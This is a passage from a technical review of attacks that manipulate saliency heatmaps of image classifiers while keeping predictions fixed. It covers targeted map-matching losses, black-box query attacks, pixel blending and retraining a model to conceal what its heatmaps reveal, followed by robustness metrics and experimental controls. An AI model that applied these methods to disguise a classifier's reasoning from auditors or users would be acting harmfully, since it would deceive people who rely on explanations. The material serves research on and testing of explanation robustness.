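$$\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}+\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}\,w^\top\delta$$

The paper gives only the second part, which rescales all the influences together and keeps the training images in the same order. The first part differs between entries and can change that order. It also lets small changes accumulate over many inputs, as they do in a linear score, so the claim that high dimension makes influence functions fragile has better support than the printed derivation provides.

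The experimental evidence on the effect of dimension is mixed. Ghorbani and colleagues found heatmaps more robust on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet and attribute this to the smaller images. But they also used a different network and measured overlap among the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, where chance gives about 10%. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) found the attack very effective on flower images of 128 by 128 pixels, but also effective on MNIST's 28 by 28 digits with a large budget of 0.3. Enlarging the same images and retraining the same architecture would be a more direct test, like Tanay and Griffin's experiment with digits of different sizes.

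### Several units can reorder the pixels

With more than one unit, the gradient is a mixture of several weight patterns, and changing the mixture changes the ranking of the pixels. The score $x_1x_2$ is a convenient case, because it is exactly a network with two units that square their inputs:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

At $(1.0,\,0.9)$, the first unit receives 1.9 and contributes almost the whole score. The second unit receives 0.1, and the sign of that value decides which input ranks first. The heatmap step changes the second unit's input from 0.1 to −0.1 and leaves the first at 1.9. The step against the score lowers the first unit's input to 1.7 and leaves the second at 0.1. An attacker can thus change the ranking through units that contribute little to the score.

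Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the general network $S=\sum_jv_j\,g(w_j^\top x)$, assuming that the weight vectors are perpendicular to each other. They find that a step of a given L2 length changes the gradient most when it follows the weight vector of the unit with the largest $|v_j\,g''(w_j^\top x)|\,\|w_j\|_2^2$. The gradient of the score combines the weight vectors of all the units, so it generally points in a different direction. The two directions are parallel only if a single unit contributes to the gradient. They also say that the directions could be parallel if $g'=g''$, but equal derivatives wouldn't remove the other units from the gradient.

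Two directions can be non-parallel without being close to independent. If $h$ units contribute equally to the gradient, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is $1/\sqrt h$. The angle is 45 degrees for two units, 60 for four and about 84 for a hundred. In a wide network, an attacker could then move far in the direction that most changes the gradient with little effect on the score.

To test this on a trained network, Ghorbani and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier, replaced its ReLUs with softplus and retrained it to 73% accuracy. For 1,000 images, they measured the angle between the gradient of the score and the direction that most changes this gradient. For the 200 flower images, they also measured the angle between the loss gradient and the direction that most changes the influence of the top training image.

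| Explanation | Images | Range of angles on the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient map | 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | About 30 to 150 degrees |
| Influence functions | 200 flower images | About 75 to 105 degrees |

They conclude that the directions are generally orthogonal. This is a fair description for influence functions, since an angle of 75 degrees corresponds to a cosine of only 0.26. The evidence is weaker for heatmaps. The direction that most changes the gradient has no natural sign, because moving forwards or backwards along it changes the gradient by the same amount. An angle of 60 degrees could equally be recorded as 120, so an average near 90 is little evidence of orthogonality. The spread is more informative. Two random directions among CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values would almost always be within 3 degrees of perpendicular, so angles well outside that range mean that the two directions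 are substantially aligned for some images.

This angle also concerns the raw gradient, while the attacks change the normalised map. For $x_1x_2$, all steps of the same length change the raw gradient equally, including the step that barely affects the map. A more direct test would measure the angle between the score's gradient and $\nabla_{x'}D$, the direction the attack follows.

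## Steering a heatmap towards a chosen picture

The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues mostly disrupt a heatmap, and even their targeted version only makes one region brighter. Dombrowski and colleagues instead alter an image until its heatmap matches a complete target map, pixel by pixel, while the network's output stays almost the same. In one example, the heatmap of the altered photograph shows the words "this explanation was manipulated".

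### A loss with two terms

Let $h(x)$ be the heatmap of image $x$, $h^t$ the target map, and $g(x)$ the network's outputs for all classes. The attacker starts from $x$ and looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L(x')=\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

The first term is the distance to the target map, and the second is the change in the network's output. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much map error the attacker will accept to keep the output steady. If $\gamma$ is too small, the search may match the target map by changing the prediction. If it is too large, the search keeps the output steady but brings the map only slightly closer to the target.

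The example $S=x_1x_2$ from the previous section shows what the second term does. At $(1.0,\,0.9)$ the normalised map is $(0.474,\,0.526)$. Suppose the target is $(0.6,\,0.4)$, which is the map at every point where $x_2=1.5\,x_1$. The nearest such point is about $(0.72,\,1.08)$, where the score drops from 0.90 to 0.78. At about $(0.77,\,1.16)$ the map also matches the target, but the score is still 0.90. Keeping the output constant therefore moves the point only 4% further from the original.

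In the main experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the map term by $10^{11}$ and the output term by $10^6$, so $\gamma=10^{-5}$. The factors are this large because the map's scores add up to 1. The average score over the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image is about 0.00002, and a typical squared difference between two maps is around $4\times10^{-10}$. Their tests on other architectures hold the logits constant and multiply the output term by only 10. A tester therefore can't copy $\gamma$ from one setup to another, and should check both terms separately at the end of a run.

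Neither term penalises the size of the perturbation. It tends to stay small because the search starts at the original image and moves in short steps, but nothing guarantees this.

### What the attack keeps from FGSM

Each iteration takes a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ and clamps the result:

$$x'\leftarrow\mathrm{clamp}\big(x'-\eta\,\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L(x')\big)$$

Like FGSM, the attack keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the image using the input gradient of an objective the attacker chooses. Unlike FGSM, it doesn't take the sign of the gradient, it uses more than one step, and it sets no limit on the size of the perturbation. Clamping keeps the pixel values valid but, unlike the projection in PGD, doesn't keep the image close to the original.

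Dropping the sign makes sense when the aim is to match a map exactly. FGSM is designed to raise the loss as much as possible, so moving every pixel to its limit helps. Here the attacker wants to stop when the heatmap matches the target. Unsigned steps usually shrink with the gradient as the match improves, whereas signed steps of a fixed length would keep overshooting. A tester who needs results at a fixed budget could still use this loss with signed steps and a projection, preferably with a decreasing step length.

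Like the earlier heatmap attacks, the search runs on a softplus version of the network. Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising the sharpness $\beta$ during the search, from 10 at the start to about 32 halfway and 100 at the end. DenseNet-121 needed values from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus network's heatmap did not resemble the real network's.

### The experiment on VGG-16

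The main experiment used a pre-trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, and 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. In each run, Dombrowski and colleagues picked two test images at random, took the heatmap of one as the target, and altered the other so that its heatmap would match. In a typical pair, the altered image shows a dog and the target heatmap comes from a picture of a cat.

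The six methods were the gradient map, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. Pattern attribution is ordinary backpropagation with each weight multiplied by a pattern value learned from data. The paper describes the search as a few thousand iterations of gradient descent, but its supplement lists 500 for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods. The other architectures took 2,000 to 4,000 iterations.

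All the altered images kept their original class, and the median change in the output vector had a length on the order of 0.001. This makes the result easier to interpret than some of those from Ghorbani and colleagues, where confidence rose sharply as the heatmap changed. If every class probability barely changes, a change in confidence can't explain why the heatmap now shows a cat.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared the maps with the target by structural similarity, correlation and mean squared error, and all three measures showed a close match. The paper and its supplement give these scores only as plots, so there are no exact figures to compare a new attack with. The same measures showed that the altered images were very similar to the originals, but they can't be converted into an L-infinity budget, so it is hard to say whether the attack is stronger than the earlier ones at, for example,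 8 levels.

The attack also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, with comparable scores for the gradient map. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is limited to two example images with LRP.

### Why a small change can turn the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack with geometry. The gradient map depends only on the score of the predicted class, called $g$ here. The images with the same score as the original form a surface, just as points at the same height form a contour line on a hiking map. An attacker who holds $g$ constant moves the image along this surface. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the surface has 150,527 dimensions, so there are many ways to move.

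The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of constant score, because a small move $u$ changes the score by about $\nabla g^\top u$, which must be zero for a move along the surface. The gradient's direction can therefore change along the surface only where the surface bends. On a circle of radius $r$, the perpendicular turns by $1/r$ radians per unit of distance. This rate is the circle's curvature, so the gradient turns faster where the surface bends more tightly.

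To turn this into a bound, Dombrowski and colleagues use the gradient divided by its length, $h=\nabla g/\|\nabla g\|$, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged. A surface in many dimensions can bend differently in different directions, and its principal curvatures measure these bends. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest in absolute value, then for two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the surface,

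$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d(p,p_0)$$

Here $d(p,p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus, and $C$ is a constant. The proof has four steps:

1. The second derivative of a softplus is at most $\beta/4$, so the size of the network's Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights.
2. The curvature of the surface equals the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, apart from its sign.
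3. If the gradient's length never falls below some positive value, this limits the curvature to $\beta C$.
4. Adding up the turns along the shortest path gives the bound.

We can check the first inequality on the curve $x_1x_2=0.9$. The points $(1.0,\,0.9)$ and $(0.9,\,1.0)$ are about 0.1415 apart along this curve. The largest curvature between them is 0.745, so the normalised gradient can change by at most 0.1055. It actually changes by 0.1051, a turn of about 6 degrees.

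The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The network uses softplus activations with a finite $\beta$.
- The gradient is never too short near the image. Where it is almost zero, a tiny change can reverse its direction.
- The part of the surface near the image is connected, so a path between the two images exists.
- The two images have exactly the same score. Real attacks meet this condition only approximately.

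Two points can be much farther apart along the surface than in a straight line, just as points far apart on a sheet of paper can almost touch when it is crumpled. Two nearly identical images can therefore have very different heatmaps without violating the bound.

The bound is too loose to certify a real network. Two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only if $\beta\,C\,d$ is below 2. But $C$ contains products of the sizes of all the weight matrices. If each of 16 layers had a weight matrix of size 10 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), the largest term would be $10^{32}$. The theorem is more useful for showing that the bound depends on the weights and the sharpness of the activation.

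An upper limit that lets the gradient turn a long way also doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed, because matching a cat's heatmap requires turning the gradient in one particular direction out of many. The evidence that this is possible comes from the experiments. The theorem also covers only the gradient map, while the attack also worked on LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar theory to hold for such methods but do not prove it.

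### What happens to the bound for ReLU

As $\beta$ grows, a softplus approaches a ReLU and the right-hand side, $\beta\,C\,d$, goes to infinity. In the limit, the surface of equal output consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, and the gradient changes direction only at those edges, where it does so abruptly.

The earlier score $x_1+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$ has such an edge at $x_2=0.5$. Even a tiny step across it turns the gradient by about 72 degrees, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,3)$. A softplus makes this turn gradual. Its slope rises from 10% to 90% of its full value over a distance of $4.4/\beta$, which is 0.44 for $\beta=10$ and 0.044 for $\beta=100$.

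*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarizes this intuition by describing a ReLU network's prediction as piecewise linear and its attribution as piecewise constant. This is correct for the gradient map, but gradient × input also changes within each linear piece because the pixel values change.

A follow-up by largely the same team, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, gives a simpler bound that doesn't require a constant output. This fits real attacks better, since they always change the output a little. The raw gradient changes by at most the largest norm of the Hessian times the length of any path between the two images. The path can be a straight line, so its length is the L2 norm of the perturbation.

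The follow-up also extends its analysis to ReLU networks, using only the weights to limit how far the gradient can jump. No valid limit of this kind can shrink to zero along with the perturbation, because an image may lie right next to an edge. The limit therefore can't guarantee that tiny changes to the image leave the heatmap unchanged.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

The attack by Dombrowski and colleagues needs the weights. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, get by with black-box access to a system that returns both its output scores and its heatmap for every image. They minimise the same kind of two-term loss, but estimate its gradient with an evolution strategy, a search that tries random variations and favours the better ones. Their algorithm, AttaXAI, draws $n$ images $z_k$ from a normal distribution around the current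 image $x$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and computes the loss for each. The estimate is

$$\nabla_x\mathcal L\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal L(z_k)\,\frac{z_k-x}{\sigma^2}$$

The search gives the most weight to directions that led to a high loss, then moves the opposite way. It doesn't need softplus, because it compares heatmaps at separate points instead of differentiating the heatmap. Some of the sampled images lie beyond an edge of the ReLU network's surface, so the search can pick up a jump in the heatmap that the second derivative doesn't capture.

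Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image and attacked 100 random pairs of images for each combination of model, dataset and explanation method. The five explanation methods were the gradient map, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. The altered images kept their classes. The table gives the average losses after 10,000 and 50,000 queries.

| Model and dataset | Distance to target map, 10,000 → 50,000 queries | Change in output, 10,000 → 50,000 queries |
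|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | $1.2\times10^{-9}$ → $7.9\times10^{-10}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ → $5.6\times10^{-6}$ |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | $7.5\times10^{-10}$ → $5.6\times10^{-10}$ | $1.9\times10^{-5}$ → $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ → $8.2\times10^{-7}$ | $3.6\times10^{-4}$ → $4.1\times10^{-5}$ |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | $1.4\times10^{-6}$ → $1.0\times10^{-6}$ | $7.4\times10^{-5}$ → $1.3\times10^{-5}$ |

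The distances to the target are tiny, but so are the scores in the maps. If the scores add up to 1, as in the experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, the average score for VGG-16 on ImageNet is about $2\times10^{-5}$. A mean squared error of $7.9\times10^{-10}$ corresponds to a typical error of $2.8\times10^{-5}$ per pixel, which is larger than the average score. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues say that most settings on this network reached about $10^{-10}$, which corresponds to a typical error of about half the average score. Their example images look convincing, but these figures don't support the claim that the altered maps are essentially identical to the targets. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also concede that a smaller distance does not always make an attack look more convincing.

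The last 40,000 queries reduced the distance to the target by only 25% to 34%, and many runs levelled off after about 25,000. Over the same 40,000 queries, the mean squared change to the image roughly tripled, from 0.010 to about 0.033, which is a typical change of 0.18 per value. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is about 46 levels out of 255, which is plainly visible. If they are standardised, it is about 10 levels, which fits the published pictures better but is still more than the usual limit of 8. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore do better to stop early.

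The gradient map was the easiest to steer on every model. Guided backpropagation was the hardest on VGG-16 and MobileNet, and Vitrack Tamam and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the five methods. But on Inception v3 it was about as easy to steer as the gradient map, so its robustness seems to depend on the network.

### Changing the map in one step without gradients

The one-step attack by Pesce and colleagues blends pixels from an image of the second most likely class into the original. It also works without the model's weights, though the attacker needs a collection of images from that class. It is designed only to change the heatmap, not to produce a chosen one.

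Pesce and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, ViT-B16, on ImageNet with three explanation methods: gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over several reference inputs. They measured the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the original scores, so two maps with the same total but no overlap would differ by 200%. The table gives results for a blend of 0.06 using the top 20% of positively scored values, and for Gaussian noise at the same settings. Figures in brackets are average changes in confidence, in percentage points.

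| Model | Explanation | Blended pixels | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient map | 68.9% (3.3) | 58.3% (1.3) |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 71.5% (3.2) | 63.0% (1.3) |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% (3.2) | 58.1% (1.3) |
| ViT-B16 | Gradient map | 84.7% (2.1) | 49.2% (0.7) |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 76.8% (3.5) | 33.1% (0.7) |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 129.3% (3.3) | 68.7% (0.7) |

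The attack's advantage over noise is large on the transformer but modest on the ResNet-18. When Pesce and colleagues blended in only the top 1% of values on the ResNet-18, noise changed the integrated-gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps more than the attack did at every strength they tried.

Noise also changed the heatmaps more than the attack did when we compare settings that changed the confidence by similar amounts, instead of settings of equal strength. On the ResNet-18, noise at a strength of 0.12 changed the integrated-gradients map by 83.6% and the confidence by 2.9 points, while the attack at 0.06 changed them by 71.5% and 3.2 points. On the transformer, noise at 0.15 changed the same kind of map by 65.3% and the confidence by 1.7 points, while the attack at 0.03 changed them by 49.1% and 1.5 points. Stronger noise may be easier to see, so this doesn't prove that noise is the better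 attack. But much of the effect seems to come from the fragility of the heatmaps themselves, and less from the choice of pixels.

The choice of picture matters somewhat. On CIFAR-10, pictures from the second most likely class changed the maps at least as much as pictures from other classes, and pictures that the model classified with high confidence worked better than those it classified with less confidence. Confidence can change by an average of 3 points even when the model assigns a few images to a different class, so a tester repeating the attack should count those images separately.

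An attacker who controls the model can change its heatmaps without altering any images. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed this in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* by retraining three ImageNet networks. The networks' heatmaps changed across the validation set, while their accuracy fell by about 2 points.

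## Measuring the change and judging what it shows

An attack on a prediction either changes the class or doesn't, but a heatmap can change by any amount, so whether a heatmap attack counts as a success depends on how the change is measured. The usual measures can indicate a complete change where a viewer would see almost none.

### Four measures on a small map

Suppose a heatmap has 7 by 7 pixels. The seven pixels in column 4 share all the importance equally and the other 42 have none, so the map shows a vertical line. Four common measures compare such a map with the one after an attack:

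- Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ most important pixels that remain in the top $k$. If $S_k$ is the set of top pixels before the attack and $T_k$ the set afterwards, it equals $|S_k\cap T_k|/k$.
- Spearman rank correlation ranks all the pixels in each map, gives tied pixels their average rank, and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated maps.
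- The centre-of-mass shift is the distance between the two maps' centres of mass, which the mass-centre attack tries to increase.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows at the same position in both maps and averages the results.

For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, the structural similarity is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

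The constants prevent division by zero. They are usually $(0.01L)^2$ and $(0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of the scores. The table uses windows of 3 by 3 pixels.

| Change to the line | Top-7 intersection | Spearman correlation | Centre shift | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves to column 5 | 0% | −0.17 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Moves to column 7 | 0% | −0.17 | 3 | 0.20 |
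| Splits equally between columns 1 and 7 | 0% | −0.26 | 0 | 0.00 |

Moving the line by one column reduces the top-7 intersection to zero. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, one column is less than half a percent of the width, so a viewer would see the same map. The intersection and the rank correlation can't distinguish this shift from a move to the edge, because they compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position.

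Structural similarity even ranks the two moves in the wrong order. Windows that contain both lines in different columns have a negative covariance and score about −0.5, which offsets the perfect scores of the empty windows. The problem is worst for maps with thin lines or speckles, whereas a bright band 20 pixels wide would keep 95% of its top pixels after moving by one column.

The centre shift measures both moves correctly but misses the split, because the average position stays the same when all the importance moves to the edges. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the centre shift agreed best of their three measures with how different the maps looked, though they give no figure for the agreement.

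Rank correlation has another weakness on large maps because it weights every pixel equally. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, the top 1,000 are only 2% of the total. If these kept their ranks and the other 98% were shuffled at random, the correlation would be only about 0.06.

### Allowing for small shifts

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that the usual measures penalise small shifts so heavily that random noise looks like a strong attack. They propose LENS (short for "locality-sensitive"), which also counts near misses. Let $N_w(S)$ contain every pixel within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of some pixel in $S$. The two main versions are

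$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T_k\cap N_w(S_k)|}{k},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|S_k\cap N_w(T_k)|}{k}$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and precision is the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. With $w=1$, both are 100% when the line in the small map moves to column 5, and 0% when it moves to column 7 or splits.

A tester needs both numbers because if the new top pixels all gather in one corner of the old bright area, recall is 100% even though most of that area has gone dark. Kamath and colleagues also apply the idea to rank correlation by averaging each map over small windows before ranking the pixels.

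They repeated the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues on SqueezeNet, using integrated gradients and the top 1,000 pixels. The last column of the table uses a variant that keeps the chosen pixels apart. It picks the highest-scoring pixel, rules out its neighbours, and repeats until it has 1,000.

| Perturbation | Top-1,000 intersection | LENS recall, $w=3$ | LENS recall, $w=3$, spaced-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
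| Random signs | 31.3% | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| Mass-centre attack | 8.7% | 39.9% | 72.2% |
| Top-k attack | 5.4% | 28.2% | 73.0% |

The first two columns of figures show that random noise mostly moves importance by a few pixels, and that the plain intersection exaggerates this effect. The top-k attack moves most of the importance further. LENS, which allows for small shifts, therefore widens the gap between noise and this attack from 26 to 56 percentage points, making the attack look more distinctive. Kamath and colleagues' conclusion that the fragility of heatmaps is an effect of fragile measures is stronger than these ImageNet results support.

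Spaced-out recall is hard to interpret without a chance level, and none is reported. A 7-by-7 square around each of 1,000 randomly scattered pixels would cover about 61% of a 227-by-227 image, and spacing the pixels apart increases the coverage. Two unrelated sets of spaced-out pixels could therefore score well over 60%, so 73% may mean very little. The problem is worse on smaller images. One 128-by-128 flower photograph had an intersection of 14% and a spaced-out recall of 95% with $w=2$, but randomly scattered pixels would give about 78%.

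Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare heatmaps of flower photographs before and after noise or an attack, and reported that 70% of the results agreed with LENS and 30% with the top-k intersection. This is weak evidence because they counted an answer for the intersection only if the viewer preferred the original map, but for LENS if the viewer found the maps the same, found them different but both relevant to the image, or preferred the altered one.

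They also tried attacking LENS precision directly, but this attack was weaker than the original, even when measured by LENS precision. The published LENS scores therefore come from attacks that weren't designed to lower them, and a better attack might well do so.

For a new test, it makes sense to report the plain intersection, LENS precision and recall with a small $w$, and the centre shift. Each measure needs a chance level, which a tester can estimate by comparing heatmaps of unrelated images.

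### Controls for a fair test

The first control is random noise with the same budget. In the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, noise left fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place, so an attack that leaves 25% has achieved little beyond what noise does. The effect of noise differs between explanation methods. In tests by Kamath and colleagues on a ResNet-50, random-sign noise left 38% of the top pixels in place for the simple gradient map, 26% for integrated gradients and 10% for LRP.

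The noisy images must also keep their class. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to an image, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies.

A tester should also run an ordinary FGSM attack on the label with the same budget. If this changes the heatmap as much as the dedicated attack does, then using the heatmap's own gradient gave no advantage. The comparison should include only images that keep their class. Reversing the sign of the step lowers the loss, so more images keep their class. The reversed step also tests whether higher confidence alone changes the heatmap, which matters because confidence rose sharply in some of the published examples. Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks only with random signs.

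As explained earlier, the final heatmap and class must come from the original ReLU network.

Checking that the predicted class stayed the same is not enough, and even the confidence can barely change when the logits change a lot. With a single rival class, a logit lead of 7 gives a confidence of 99.9%, and doubling the lead to 14 raises it by less than 0.1 percentage points. Such a large change in the logits may justify a different heatmap. Reporting the change in the logits makes these cases visible.

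Kiourti and colleagues build this control into their definition of similar images. Two images count as similar only if they are close in L2 distance and their logits for the predicted class differ by at most $\delta$. To find such images, they train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They then average the L2 distances between the original image's heatmap and those of the generated images.

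The idea is sound, but the experiments apply it loosely. They use $\delta=5$, and raising one logit by 5 while the others stay fixed can take a prediction from 50% to 99.3% confidence. As printed, the training loss term meant to keep the logits close becomes zero only once the logit has fallen by at least $\delta$, so it pushes them apart. An average over generated images is also a poor measure of the worst change an attacker could cause.

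Kiourti and colleagues trained a good and a poor network on each of three datasets and found that their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order on both networks. With an older measure, based on the heatmaps of nearby training images, the order changed. They take the consistent ranking as evidence that their measure isolates weaknesses of the methods. However, their definition does not normalise the heatmaps, so methods that produce smaller scores would look more robust on any network. This could also explain the consistent ranking.

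Their results also show why stability can't be the only criterion. They compared the methods by fidelity, which measures how well the summed scores of a group of pixels predict the drop in the output when a baseline replaces those pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. A method that returned the same picture for every image would be perfectly stable but wouldn't explain any of the model's outputs.

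### Heatmaps under plain FGSM

Several studies ran FGSM against the label and then looked at the heatmaps. *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (Nur and Sadat, 2024) used 189 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73%, but the heatmaps seemed to change very little. Nur and Sadat kept the top 15% of pixels in each heatmap and measured their overlap with a mask of the object, dividing the shared area by the combined area.

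| Explanation | Clean images | FGSM | Iterated attack, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% |
| LIME | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% |
| SmoothGrad | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% |

LIME fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the image. The small differences don't show that the heatmaps stayed the same, because Nur and Sadat compared each map with the object and not with the map for the clean image. Two maps could each cover a different third of a dog and get the same score. Nur and Sadat acknowledge that their measures may not be sensitive enough. The study also has no noise control, and it combines images that kept their class with images that did not.

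A student project by Fenoy and Ciontos, *Performance evaluation of Explainable AI methods against adversarial noise*, reached almost the opposite result. They directly compared clean and attacked maps for 100 photographs, using Grad-CAM and SIDU, a method that uses no gradients.

| FGSM budget | Spearman correlation, Grad-CAM | Spearman correlation, SIDU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | −0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
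| 0.1 | −0.04 | 0.29 |

They conclude that SIDU is more robust and suspect this is because it doesn't depend on gradients. But the budget grows fourteenfold while the correlations hardly change, which is odd if the perturbation itself alters the maps. The predicted class also changes in their four example images, for instance from llama to gazelle, so the later map may explain a different prediction. Without a noise control or separate results for images that kept their class, the correlations can't show how fragile either method is.

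*Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used FGSM and two stronger attacks to change the predictions of a VGG-16 network. Almost all the explanation methods produced maps for the predicted class that looked the same before and after the attack. The paper treats this as a fault, since an explanation should change when the decision does. *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM* (2022) also uses FGSM but introduces three measures of its own, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other studies.

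When FGSM changes the predicted class, the correct heatmap may change too, so a heatmap that stays the same may be wrong. These experiments are therefore weak evidence of fragility unless the tester separates images that change class from those that don't. For images that change class, the tester can compute heatmaps for both the old and new classes on the original and perturbed images. Comparing them shows whether the perturbation changed the explanation of a given class or only which class the network chose.

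### Is the method at fault, or the network?

An attack that passes all the controls suggests that the heatmap is unreliable, because it explains the same decision differently for two images that look identical. Ghorbani and colleagues reject the stronger claim that the explanation method is broken. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is to tiny changes at one input, and it does this correctly both before and after the perturbation. The maps differ because the network's sensitivity changes quickly between nearby inputs. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based explanations, likewise reports that recent research attributes the problem to weaknesses in the network, such as decision boundaries that are not smooth.

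This defence is convincing for the simple gradient map. In the earlier example $S=x_1x_2$, the map gives the correct gradient at both points, although a different input is more important at each, so a map that stayed the same would not be showing the gradient.

The defence is weaker for other methods. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, so its map doesn't show the network's sensitivity at either image. For integrated gradients, completeness guarantees only the total of the scores, so the maps before and after an attack can both have the correct total but divide it differently among the pixels. The total alone doesn't justify either division.

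The choice of method also matters on a fixed network. On the same ResNet-50, random signs left nearly four times as many top pixels in place for the gradient map as for LRP. Allowing shifts of three pixels still left a large gap, 79% for the gradient map against 25% for LRP. The result therefore depends on both the network and the method, and comparing several methods on one network, or one method on several networks, helps to separate their effects.

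Whether the defence helps a user depends on what the heatmap is for. An engineer who wants to know how a network responds near a particular image can still use a gradient map, and can learn something true about the network from a successful attack. But the map may not describe how the network behaves on slightly different images.

For a doctor choosing where to take a biopsy, at least one of two conflicting heatmaps is a poor guide, even if both gradients are correct. The same applies to a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant, and to an auditor checking whether a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. These users need reasons that hold for all practically identical inputs, and blaming the network for the conflict doesn't provide them.

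Many users also read a heatmap as a causal claim, for example that a scan was classified as malignant because of the bright region. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that most attribution methods support such claims only under assumptions that studies rarely state. It also cites Krishna and others, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, even without an attack. A user who wouldn't trust a heatmap after an attack had reduced its rank correlation with the original to 0.5 should therefore be equally cautious about a single heatmap from an unaltered image.

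### Who would gain from an attack

Ghorbani and colleagues warn that an attacker could change a heatmap to draw attention away from the relevant part of an image, and that this would be hard to detect because the predicted class stays the same. But someone who can alter an image enough to change its heatmap can often change the prediction too, which usually matters more. Changing only the heatmap makes sense if the attacker already likes the decision and wants to influence what a person does next, or to hide the reason for the decision.

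An outsider mounting the most direct attacks needs the network's weights, the explanation method and control over the exact pixel values that reach the model. Resizing or compressing the image first may remove part of the perturbation. The query-based attack described earlier works without the weights, but an operator could hinder it by limiting queries or withholding exact heatmap values.

A model's owner can manipulate its heatmaps more easily and may have a stronger motive. A company that wants to hide a classifier's reliance on a protected characteristic could use Heo and colleagues' method of retraining a model to change its heatmaps. Nur and Sadat cite related work by Dimanov and others on models that conceal unfairness from several explanation methods. A test with perturbed images would not reveal such concealment, so an auditor also needs evidence that doesn't come from heatmaps,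 such as how predictions change when the characteristic changes.

The heatmap attacks described here are all laboratory experiments, and the medical and financial cases that Ghorbani and colleagues discuss are hypothetical. None of these studies documents an attack in everyday use, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, since people have no obvious reason to investigate when the prediction hasn't changed.

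For most users, ordinary variation is probably a more immediate concern than a deliberate attack. Two scans of the same patient differ in noise, position and image processing. A hospital could measure how much its heatmaps vary across repeated scans, which would be more relevant to its decisions than the result of a worst-case attack.

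## Making heatmaps harder to manipulate

A defender can leave the classifier unchanged and compute its heatmap more stably, or train the classifier so that its gradients vary less between similar images. The first approach takes less computation, but the new heatmap may no longer explain the classifier.

### Smoothing only the explanation

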